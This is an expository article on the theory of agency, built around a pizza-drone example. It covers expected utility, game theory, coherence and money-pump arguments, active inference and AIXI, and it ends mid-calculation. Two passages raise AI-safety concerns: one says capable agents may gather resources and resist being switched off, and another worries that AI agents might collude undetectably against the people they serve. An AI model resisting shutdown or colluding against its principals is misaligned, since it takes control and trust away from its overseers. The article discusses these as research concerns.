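# Optimal agents, how aligned agents interact, and why scale may bring agency

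## What an agent is and the tools used to describe one

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, and that people can usefully describe as pursuing a goal. A thermostat, which registers a temperature and switches the heating on or off, is a borderline case. A chess engine fits better because it plans many moves ahead towards checkmate. A person fits best, since people also choose and revise their goals and pursue them for years. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) puts these three on a scale and asks what increases along it. A theory of agency is an attempt to answer that question and to predict how a system with given goals and beliefs will act.

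Most of the theory is about an idealisation called the optimal agent, which takes the best available actions given its beliefs and goals. No real system is optimal except on trivial problems. When several optimal agents share a world, each has to predict, trust or join the others. Game theory studies these interactions. There is a separate argument that AI systems come closer to the idealisation as they become larger and more capable.

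The word "usefully" matters in the definition of an agent. You can predict everything a thermostat will do from its wiring diagram, so describing it as having a goal adds very little. Nobody can predict what a strong chess engine will do by reading its code, but a club player who assumes the engine is trying to win can predict a good deal. Levine recommends taking this approach, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, to AI agents.

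A single scale of agency may be too simple. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) note that definitions of "agent" vary with the purpose, and they prefer a profile of seven capacities, each a matter of degree: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning (with self-monitoring), learning and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room scores low, but not zero, on most of these. On this view, two systems can both be agents without either being more of an agent than the other. Anyone designing a formal test of agency therefore has to decide whether to measure a single scale or a profile.

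### The loop of observation and action

Levine explains the difference between goals and beliefs with a pizza delivery drone. Its goal may be harmless, but if its map labels a highway as the delivery address, it will set the pizza down in traffic. With a few invented numbers, the same example can illustrate all the basic definitions.

At each step the world is in some state, which theorists call hidden because the agent does not see it. The agent instead receives an observation, which depends on the state but is noisy and incomplete. It then chooses an action, and the world moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the action and chance. For the drone, the hidden state is whether the customer's yard or a road is underneath it. The observation is a blurry camera's reading of either "grass" or "tarmac". The drone can land, take a reading, or fly home with the pizza.

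The history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that gives the next action for every history. It is usually written π(a | h), the probability of action a after history h. "Take one reading, land if it is grass, otherwise fly home" and "land at once" are both policies. A policy is more than a plan because it covers histories that may never occur.

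These definitions don't depend on what goes on inside the agent. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start from what an agent does and leave open whether it thinks. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes no distinction between an agent and its policy. The same definitions apply to AI agents built on language models. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), the policy corresponds to the model's parameters, and the actions are mostly pieces of text.

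An agent's world model is its set of beliefs about how observations arise and what its actions lead to. The drone's world model contains the map and some allowance for the map's errors. Suppose the drone starts with a probability of 0.8 that the map is right about this spot and 0.2 that the spot is a road. These starting probabilities are its prior. Suppose also that the camera gives "grass" 90% of the time over a yard and 20% of the time over a road.

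Now the camera returns "tarmac". Bayes's rule gives the new probability of each possibility, which is its prior times the probability of the observation if that possibility is true, divided by the sum of these products over all possibilities.

P(yard | tarmac) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.24 = 1/3

After one reading, the drone has gone from fairly confident in its map to fairly doubtful. It can also use the prior to predict a reading before it comes in. The chance of "grass" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

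Theorists often put the prior on whole environments instead of on states within one environment. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) defines an environment as a rule that gives the probability of the next observation for any history and action. "The map is right here" and "the map is wrong here" then count as two environments. The drone's prior covers both, and the arithmetic does not change. This version is more convenient when an agent starts out knowing very little about the world.

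A utility function represents an agent's goals by assigning a number to each outcome, and the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. Representing goals this way needs a separate justification. Reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and adding up the rewards is one way to get a utility for the whole history. For example, the drone could receive 10 for a pizza in the yard, −20 for a pizza on the road and 0 for flying home.

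Many models also discount, which means that they count later rewards for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A discount factor of 0.95 has the same effect as a 5% chance, at every step, that the battery fails and nothing more happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician John Nash pointed out this equivalence for games that the same players repeat.

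The drone can now compare policies. Landing at once has an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Suppose the battery allows at most one camera reading, which takes one step. If the drone takes the reading and lands only if the result is "grass", it ends up in the yard with probability 0.72 and on the road with probability 0.04, for an expected reward of 7.2 − 0.8 = 6.4. Discounting by 0.95 for the delay leaves 6.08, so looking first is better, as it would be with any discount factor above 0.625.

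### What "optimal" is relative to

"Look, then land on grass" is the optimal policy for this drone. If any of the assumptions change, it may stop being optimal, even with the same sky, road and camera.

Suppose first that the utility function changes, so that the owner treats a pizza on the highway as only a lost pizza, at −1 instead of −20. Landing now has an expected reward of 10/3 − 2/3 = 8/3 even after a reading of "tarmac". Since this is above zero, the reading can no longer change what the drone should do, and the optimal policy is to land at once.

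The drone may also land without looking because of its beliefs, even if the −20 stays the same. With a prior of 0.99 in its map, it would still be about 93% confident in the map after seeing "tarmac", so landing without looking would again maximize its expected utility. If the map is wrong, the pizza lands in traffic, but the policy was still optimal in the technical sense. Russell and Subramanian note that rationality in this sense does not require omniscience, because the agent takes the expectation over its own beliefs.

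The set of possible environments also matters, and it is easier to overlook. The drone's prior covers only yards and roads. If the spot is really a pond covered in green weed, that possibility has a prior of zero, and Bayes's rule will keep it at zero however many camera readings the drone takes. An agent that is optimal over the environments in its set can therefore do very badly in one its designer left out.

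Russell and Subramanian define an optimal agent relative to a set of environments, a probability for each environment, and a utility function. The value of a policy is the average utility it earns across the environments, weighted by their probabilities. An optimal agent, which they call perfectly rational, is one whose policy has the highest value among all policies.

Comparing all policies also assumes that the agent can compute whichever one is best. There may be no program that can find the optimal policy's actions in time on the available hardware. In tournament chess, for example, a program that searched every line to the end would choose the best move in each position but lose on the clock. A bounded-optimal agent is therefore defined as one that runs the best program its particular machine can run, with thinking time counted in the result. This definition is much closer to engineering,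 but most of the theory of ideal agents uses the unbounded version, which is easier to prove things about.

Accounts differ on whether the utility function belongs to the agent. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) follows the standard theory, in which both the beliefs and the utility function belong to the agent. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as an external statement of the problem the designer wants solved, which the agent need not represent internally. For a drone that works as intended, the choice makes no practical difference. But when a system behaves as if it were maximising something its designer never wrote down, whether it is performing well depends on which view is used.

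### Several agents at once

Unlike a road, other agents may change their behavior in response to a drone's policy, so the drone's best policy is undefined until we specify what the other agents will do. Game theory studies such cases. A game consists of a set of players, the strategies (another word for policies) available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Payoffs are utilities, so they already include any concern a player has for others.

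Suppose two drones, A and B, belong to rival firms, and each has found errors in its own half of the city map. Each can send its corrections to the other or withhold them. Receiving corrections is valuable, but sending them uses battery and helps a competitor. Each drone chooses without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are as follows, with drone A's first in each pair.

| | B sends (cooperates) | B withholds (defects) |
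|---|---|---|
| **A sends (cooperates)** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A withholds (defects)** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both kept quiet than if they both confessed. Any payoffs ranked in the same order produce the dilemma. *Reciprocal and Extortive Strategies* (2018) credits these particular numbers to Robert Axelrod, who studied the repeated game. They also make steady cooperation, which earns each player 3 a round, better than taking turns exploiting each other, which averages 2.5.

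An action is dominant when it gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the other players do. Here defection, which means withholding, is dominant. If B sends, A gets 5 by withholding and 3 by sending. If B withholds, A gets 1 by withholding and 0 by sending. The same holds for B.

Many games have no dominant actions. The standard tool for analysing them is the Nash equilibrium, which Nash (1951) defined in *Non-Cooperative Games*. It is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a drone that switches alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0, but mutual cooperation is not, because a drone that switches alone raises its payoff from 3 to 5. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can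 randomise. A game may have several equilibria, and the definition gives no way to choose among them.

It also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one player better off and none worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, because each player's payoff rises from 1 to 3. None of the other three outcomes in the table allows one. Even when the payoffs are 5 and 0, the loser can gain only at the winner's expense. Dominance therefore leads to mutual defection, the only outcome that both drones would agree to leave.

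What the players know about each other also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains the main distinction, between mutual and common knowledge, with a class whose instructor is going to be late. If every student has heard this privately, it is mutual knowledge, which means they all know it, but each may think she is the only one. Once a student announces it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, which means everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

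Game theorists usually assume that the players' payoffs and rationality are common knowledge. The Prisoner's Dilemma is unusual because it requires much less: a player with a dominant action only has to know its own payoffs. By contrast, if two drones must meet on one of several identical rooftops, each should go where the other will go, which depends on where the other expects it to go.

### Two meanings of "aligned" and three of "scale"

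Agents are aligned with one another when their utility functions rank outcomes in the same way, either fully or partly. The extreme case is the common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same payoff in every outcome. An AI system is aligned with human wishes, by contrast, when it does what the relevant people want of it, whether or not other machines are present.

Either can hold without the other. The rival drones in the table may each serve their owners faithfully and still end up at 1 each. Conversely, a fleet of drones that all share the utility function with −1 for a pizza on the highway will have no conflicts among themselves and will readily help each other, which is bad for everybody on the road. Levine raises the more serious worry that AI agents that can read one another's code might cooperate against the people they work for, in ways those people could not detect.

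In claims that larger AI systems behave more like agents, "scale" can mean model size, training compute or length of reasoning. Model size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a neural network. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to set those values. For a language model, it grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, so a small model trained on enough text can use more compute than a large one. Length of reasoning is how much text a model produces before it answers or acts. A user can often increase it after training, without changing the parameters. If a model plans better when it reasons for longer, that alone is no reason to expect a model with more parameters to plan better.

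## Why an agent's goals are written as a utility function

Nothing so far justifies giving the drone's outcomes numbers such as 10, −20 and 0, or multiplying those numbers by probabilities and adding them up. Goals could take other forms. One person might refuse any risk of dropping a pizza on a highway, however small, and another might have no view on whether a cold pizza is worse than a late one. The usual justification for utility functions is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, which gives the conditions under which numbers can represent an agent's preferences.

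### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as an 80% chance of a pizza in the yard and a 20% chance of a pizza on the road. A certain outcome counts as a lottery too. The theorem concerns an agent that compares lotteries in pairs, and it has four axioms. Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, states them in roughly this form:

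- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X. If both hold, it is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it also prefers a mixture of X and Z to a mixture of Y and Z in the same proportions, whatever Z is.
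- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y.

The person who refuses any risk of a highway landing violates continuity, and the person with no view on cold and late pizzas violates completeness. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when

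Σ L(ω) u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) u(ω)

Here L(ω) is the probability of outcome ω under L, and each sum runs over all outcomes. Conversely, an agent that violates any of the axioms has no such function. As Levine notes, u is unique except that one can multiply it by a positive number or add a constant.

The drone example shows where the utility numbers come from. We assign a utility of 1 to the drone's best outcome, the yard, and 0 to its worst, the road. Flying home falls between them. By completeness and continuity, there is some probability p at which the drone is indifferent between flying home and a gamble that ends in the yard with probability p and on the road otherwise. This p is the utility of flying home. With the rewards used earlier, it is 2/3, since 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 20 = 0. By independence, we can replace "fly home" with this gamble inside any larger lottery, and the drone will be indifferent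 to the change. Every lottery therefore reduces to a single chance of the yard against the road, and the drone prefers the lottery with the higher chance of the yard.

A utility function is therefore a compact record of preferences. Three numbers determine the drone's choices among infinitely many lotteries. This doesn't imply that the drone does any arithmetic or that it should care about pizzas. The theorem also gives no reason for an agent to satisfy the axioms. People usually justify the axioms by looking at what happens to agents that violate them.

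### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each time strongly enough to pay 1 for the swap. The agent starts with A, and a trader offers it C in return for A and a payment of 1. It accepts. The trader then offers B for C and another 1, and finally A for B and another 1. The agent now has A again and is 3 poorer, although it regarded every swap as an improvement. The trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money.

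Unlike this agent, one that looked ahead might see where the trades lead and refuse the first. Dougherty (2013), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, calls this the foresight response and offers a modified pump designed to overcome it.

The simple money pump doesn't work against every violation of transitivity. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C but have no preference either way between A and C. These preferences violate transitivity, but they don't form a cycle that a trader could exploit.

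### The argument from competition

Some writers on AI safety have built a larger argument on money pumps, about which agents we should expect to find in the world. It goes as follows:

1. An agent that has no utility function will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.
2. Competition, training or the agent's own self-correction tends to eliminate dominated strategies.
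3. Highly capable agents will therefore choose as if they were maximising expected utility.
4. Agents like that pursue goals in a recognisable way. They gather resources, for example, and resist being switched off.

The pressure against waste is the easiest part to believe. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, lists three ways it could act: an agent may notice a conflict among its preferences and repair it, its designers or its training may remove the conflict, or less wasteful rivals may beat it. None of these requires a trader who sets out to exploit the conflict. In one of her examples, a company goes through three chief executives with different views of everything. It expands into textiles one week and cuts everything outside its main business the next, so it spends much of its effort undoing its own work. Reinforcement learning, which trains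 an agent by scoring its actions with a numerical reward, also penalises waste if waste lowers the score. But as Levine points out, an agent trained this way need not adopt the reward as its own utility function.

Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Grace observes that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and gives the Allais paradox as an example of their incoherence. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Removing an 89% chance of $1 million from both options in the first choice produces the second choice, so by the independence axiom, anyone who prefers the certain $1 million should also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million.

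The effort of being consistent can also outweigh the benefits. An agent with limited time and memory may do better with a few rough rules than by calculating over every outcome. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes this point and cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who argues that acting as an expected-utility maximiser can have considerable downsides and only limited benefits. So competition should remove the mistakes that are harmful and easy to fix, but it may leave the others.

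### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Thornley disputes the claim that an agent without a utility function must follow dominated strategies. People often attribute this claim to "coherence theorems", and he goes through the theorems they cite. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem has nothing to do with dominated strategies, and neither does a similar theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they are about beliefs. If an agent's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, someone can sell it a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The complete class theorem does connect dominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

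Money-pump arguments remain, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives one for each of the four axioms. These arguments depend on assumptions about how agents choose, so they are not theorems. Thornley thinks the assumption behind the argument for completeness is probably false.

Completeness has long had critics, and *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Savage and the economists Robert Aumann and Truman Bewley among them. Its defenders often say that people do eventually choose, but someone who picks between two things at random may be either indifferent or unable to compare them. Thornley separates the two cases by adding a dollar. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, you will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But adding a dollar to a Fabergé egg may well leave you undecided between the egg and a long-lost wedding album. Thornley calls this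 second case a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

An agent with a gap in its preferences looks easy to exploit. Let A be the egg, A − 1 the egg with a dollar less, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A − 1 but can't compare B with either. It has A, and a trader offers B in exchange. Since the agent doesn't prefer A to B, it may accept. The trader then offers A − 1 for B, and the agent may accept again. If it does, it ends up with A − 1 when it could have kept A.

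The agent doesn't have to make both swaps, though. Thornley proposes a rule that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, the agent refuses A − 1 and keeps B. It has lost nothing by its own standards, because it never preferred A to B. The rule protects it against every money pump for completeness.

Thornley shows that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee both the trades and its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must choose between X and Y. The rule could make it act against its preferences only if X were worse than A, so that the agent had to refuse it, and Y were worse still. But then both options would be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would have kept A.

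Completeness also matters for the other three axioms, because Gustafsson's pumps for them assume it. For transitivity, take the agent that prefers A to B and B to C without preferring C to A. If it is indifferent between A and C, a trader can get it to give up A for C by adding a small bribe, which completes the cycle of trades. If it has a gap between A and C, it may refuse the trade even with the bribe.

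Within a single run of trades, an agent that keeps B and refuses A − 1 may look no different from one that simply prefers B to A − 1. The gap in its preferences can show up across runs. Suppose that on another day the same agent turns down B plus a dollar and takes A − 1, because it can't compare those two either. If someone then offers it B, it follows the rule and keeps A − 1. The first day's choices require the utility of B to be at least that of A, and so greater than that of A − 1, while the second day's require the utility of A − 1 to be greater than that of B. No utility function over the things the agent ends up with fits both days.

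Gaps in an agent's preferences cause a different problem when risk is involved. The standard model gives such an agent a set of utility functions, and the agent prefers one option to another when every function ranks it higher. Suppose the agent has no fixed rate of exchange between apples and oranges, so each of its utility functions values an apple at w and an orange at 1 − w, with w anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. One apple and one orange for certain are worth 1 for every w. A coin toss for three apples or three oranges has an expected value of 1.5 for every w, so the agent prefers the toss. Yet it prefers neither outcome of the toss to the certain pair, because three apples are worth less than 1 when w is below 1/3, and three oranges are worth less than 1 when w is above 2/3.

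The agent therefore prefers a gamble to a guaranteed outcome, even though it prefers none of the gamble's possible results to that outcome. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) calls the principle that forbids this "negative dominance" and proves that it conflicts with independence whenever preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options. An agent with such preferences can avoid money pumps, but it must give up one of the two principles, while an agent with complete preferences can satisfy both.

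The dispute was still open in 2026. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* agrees with Thornley and adds that a 2023 paper by Petersen formalises a choice rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further and treats completeness as a source of error. When developers collect human preferences to train AI systems, they usually make people pick one of two answers and don't let them say that the answers can't be compared, so a perfectly rational person may look erratic. Levine's September 2026 survey still gives competition as one reason to expect utility maximisers, though it says only that competition "may" select for agents that are well modelled as maximising something. The case against circular preferences is strong enough to support that claim, but the case for completeness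 is much weaker, and without completeness there is no single utility function.

### Whether every agent maximises something

Even if capable agents maximise expected utility, it is unclear what that would tell us about their behavior. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has argued that it would tell us nothing. For any policy, we can define a utility function over whole histories that equals 1 if the agent does exactly what the policy prescribes at every point and 0 otherwise. Any agent that follows its policy maximises the corresponding function, even a robot that twitches at random on the floor. Knowing that an agent maximises some utility function therefore rules out no behavior, so we cannot infer from it that the agent will gather resources.

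In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, Grace grants that Shah's argument is technically sound but considers it incomplete. She replies that the original argument was about what is likely, while Shah's is about what is possible. She also distinguishes behavior that an observer can rationalize as coherent from an agent that is coherent given its actual preferences.

Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership at $5 a week. The program upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than she had at $5. Perhaps the program wanted this sequence of purchases. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and to keep her money, and weighs the two inconsistently, then the program or its makers have a reason to change it.

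Grace guesses that such repairs usually leave an agent with preferences close to its original ones. An agent that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to start caring about one particular sequence of trades. It will then waste less and pursue its old aims more effectively. The guess is plausible, but it applies only to systems that have something like preferences, and a system that moves at random may have none.

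Another way to give the claim content, suggested by the money pump, is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. If it depends only on what the agent has at the end, and more money is always better, then no such function makes it optimal to finish with A and 3 less money when the agent could have kept A. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* also finds that coherence has nontrivial content, at least in a simple kind of environment. The length of the description matters too. "Win the game" is a short goal that lets us predict many of a chess engine's moves, while the twitching robot's utility function just restates its policy.

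Shah's objection therefore changes the evidence needed to justify the worry about goal-directed AI, without refuting the worry itself. Someone has to show that the system has preferences over outcomes, and the evidence for that must come from how people build and train it, not from the axioms.

### Goals as predictions

Maximising expected utility exactly takes an enormous amount of computation, which is one reason Levine also describes agents using active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience. Active inference represents an agent's goal as a probability distribution g over observations, with no separate utility function. Observations the agent would like to receive have high probability under g. In Levine's example, a creature's g puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C, so the creature finds cold surprising and puts on a coat.

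"Surprise" has an exact meaning here: the surprise of an observation is minus the logarithm of its probability. The same quantity appears in how the agent forms beliefs. Exact use of Bayes's rule requires a sum over every possible hidden state z, which is out of reach when there are very many. The agent instead picks a belief q from some manageable family, so as to minimise the variational free energy

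F(q, x) = KL(q ‖ p(z | x)) − log p(x)

The first term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the exact Bayesian answer, and is zero when they are the same. The second is the surprise of the observation x, which doesn't depend on q. Minimising F therefore finds the belief in the family closest to the exact one. An equivalent formula for F avoids the long sum.

To choose a policy π, the agent minimises the expected free energy

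𝓕(π) = Σ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ)

with both sums running over time steps. The first term is the surprise the agent expects, measured against its goal. In the second, I is the mutual information between the hidden state and the observation, or how much the agent expects the observation to tell it about the state.

If we leave out the second term and define the utility of a history as the sum of log g(xₜ), the first term is minus the expected utility, so the agent that minimises it is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. We can also convert any bounded utility on observations into a goal distribution g, by making g proportional to e raised to the power of the utility. If the drone can observe where the pizza ends up, its rewards of 10 for the yard, 0 for flying home and −20 for the road become probabilities of about 0.99995, 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 10 trillion.

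The two descriptions differ because of the information term. For the owner who rated a pizza on the highway at −1, the drone should land whatever its camera shows, so the reading has no value to a utility maximiser. The reading still carries information about whether there is a yard below, about 0.19 in natural-logarithm units, so an active-inference drone would give up as much as 0.19 of utility to get it.

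With the original −20, a reading raised the expected reward from 4 to 6.4 before discounting, so it was worth 2.4. A utility maximiser finds this value by working through what it would do after each reading. Levine describes the information term as a substitute for this planning that takes less computation, because it credits the agent for learning one step ahead. However, the credit is 0.19 in both cases, because it depends on how much the drone learns and not on how useful that knowledge is.

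Multiplying every utility by 10 changes nothing for a utility maximiser, but it therefore makes an active-inference agent care ten times as much about its goal relative to information. The active-inference agent also violates the independence axiom, which implies that a mixture of two equally good options is as good as each of them. Suppose the agent could be sent to either of two rooms that suit it equally well, and will see which one it is in when it arrives. If it knows the room beforehand, it learns nothing on arrival. If a fair coin decides, it learns log 2, or about 0.69 nats, so it prefers the coin toss to either room chosen in advance.

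The information term also helps with an old objection to theories of this kind, which is that an agent that only wanted to avoid surprise would seemingly find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen. Suppose a hungry animal can sit in the dark, where it is certain to find no food, or look in a cupboard that is equally likely to be full or empty. Measured against the animal's own predictions, the expected surprise is 0 in the dark and 0.69 at the cupboard, so an animal that only avoided surprise would stay in the dark and starve.

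Active inference instead measures surprise against the goal distribution g. If g gives "food" a probability of 0.9 and "no food" 0.1, the expected surprise is 2.30 in the dark room and 1.20 at the cupboard. Looking in the cupboard also provides 0.69 of information, which is subtracted to give a score of 0.51. The dark room provides no information, so its score stays at 2.30. An animal with no preference between food and hunger would still look in the cupboard, out of something like curiosity. An agent whose goal distribution favors darkness and silence strongly enough will still sit in the dark, but so will a utility maximiser with the corresponding utilities.

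## AIXI, a model of the ideal learning agent

The drone could never learn that it was hovering over a pond, because its prior covered only yards and roads. To avoid such gaps, an agent needs a prior that covers every environment it might meet. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an agent that comes close. It gives some probability to every environment that a computer program can simulate, updates by Bayes's rule, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI. Hutter meant it as a standard of comparison for agents that computers can run.

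### A prior over all programs

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same probability. AIXI uses a prior that Ray Solomonoff invented in the 1960s for predicting sequences. The prior weights each program for a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, by the chance of writing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), so a program that is ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its weight.

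The prior is a precise form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Shane Legg and Hutter illustrate the need for it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone continues it with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and then gives 58. Both rules fit the data perfectly, but the prior gives the first more weight because its program is shorter.

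Solomonoff's prior works very well for pure prediction. A sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a predictor with Solomonoff's prior makes a limited number of errors on any sequence that a program can print, and that the limit is proportional to the sequence's complexity. Switching to a different universal computer changes the limit only by a constant, because a program of fixed length can translate between the two computers.

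### From the prior to an action

At each step AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. Suppose it will live for m steps. Slightly simplified from Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, its action at step t is

aₜ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

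In the first line, the argmax and each max range over the actions available at one step, and the Σ after each ranges over the percepts that might follow. In the second line, the sum covers every program p that outputs the percepts e₁…eₘ when given the actions a₁…aₘ.

The quantity ξ, called the universal mixture, is the probability AIXI gives to a series of percepts if it takes a given series of actions. The formula multiplies ξ by the total reward from now on. The sums average over what the agent might see, and the maxima reflect the assumption that the agent will choose the best action at every later step, given what it has seen by then. Bayes's rule is built into ξ, because programs that would have produced different past percepts contribute nothing and the remaining programs keep their relative weights.

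Suppose only two programs, 3 and 5 bits long, are consistent with the history, and one step remains. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalize to 0.8 and 0.2. Action a gives a reward of 0.2 in the first environment and 1 in the second. Action b gives 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second.

a: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36

b: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40

AIXI narrowly prefers b. If the second program were one bit shorter, the weights would be 2/3 and 1/3, and a would score higher, 0.47 to 0.33. A single percept twice as likely in the second environment as in the first would have the same effect. For prediction, enough evidence therefore outweighs the choice of universal computer, but that choice can still matter for an agent that also acts, however much it has seen.

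### A measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define intelligence, which they describe informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The Legg-Hutter measure of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers all computable environments μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, and V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ.

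On this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment but fails to exploit even trivial patterns in others. A crude program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it earns a little reward in almost every environment.

An agent with a high score can still fail in some cases. In an example from *Universal Intelligence*, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?", handing over the note after each "Yes". An intelligent player soon says "Yes" every time, but doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" in the thirteenth round. A player who misses the pattern might say "No" and survive. The first player still scores higher on the measure, because worlds in which a pattern continues mostly have shorter programs than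 worlds in which it stops at round thirteen.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind these weights. The measure is also hard to turn into a usable test because, as Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, a computer can only approach the measure's value in the limit.

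### How a bad prior can last for ever

AIXI maximises expected reward under its own prior, so it has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score if the measure uses the same universal computer as the prior. It also learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows. It doesn't necessarily learn what other policies would have earned, and Leike and Hutter show how badly it can perform as a result.

We can call any computable policy, however poor, the dogma, and define an environment that behaves like the usual universal mixture as long as the agent follows the dogma, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the agent first departs from it. AIXI's prior already includes this environment because it is computable in the sense the theory requires. If we choose a universal computer on which the environment's program is very short, the prior gives it a large weight.

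If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the punishing environment has about 99% of the weight, departing from the dogma is worth less than 0.01, so AIXI will follow the dogma whenever it expects a reward of more than 0.01 for doing so. Experience can't correct the mistake, because the punishing environment and the usual mixture make identical predictions until the agent disobeys. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, the dogma could be a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI would follow it and average 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2.

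The intelligence measure also depends on the choice of universal computer. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some universal computer. An AIXI built on one universal computer can score close to the minimum when the measure uses another.

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But every policy is Pareto optimal in this setting. If policy B does better than policy A in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some shared history. Some computable environment produces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes A's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. B does worse than A there, so B doesn't do at least as well as A in every environment.

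Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of universal computer. The machines in their proofs are contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine that would exclude them. Requiring that the machine be easy to simulate on some reference machine still leaves the reference machine to be chosen.

### Exploration and Thompson sampling

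The punishing environment is an extreme case of a common problem, which is that an agent can act optimally on its beliefs and so never test them. Suppose action b always pays 0.5. Action a pays either 1 every time, with probability 0.1, or 0 every time. The agent discounts by γ = 0.8 per step. If it tries a once and then keeps to whichever action is better, its expected reward, averaged over time with these discounts, is

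0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.46

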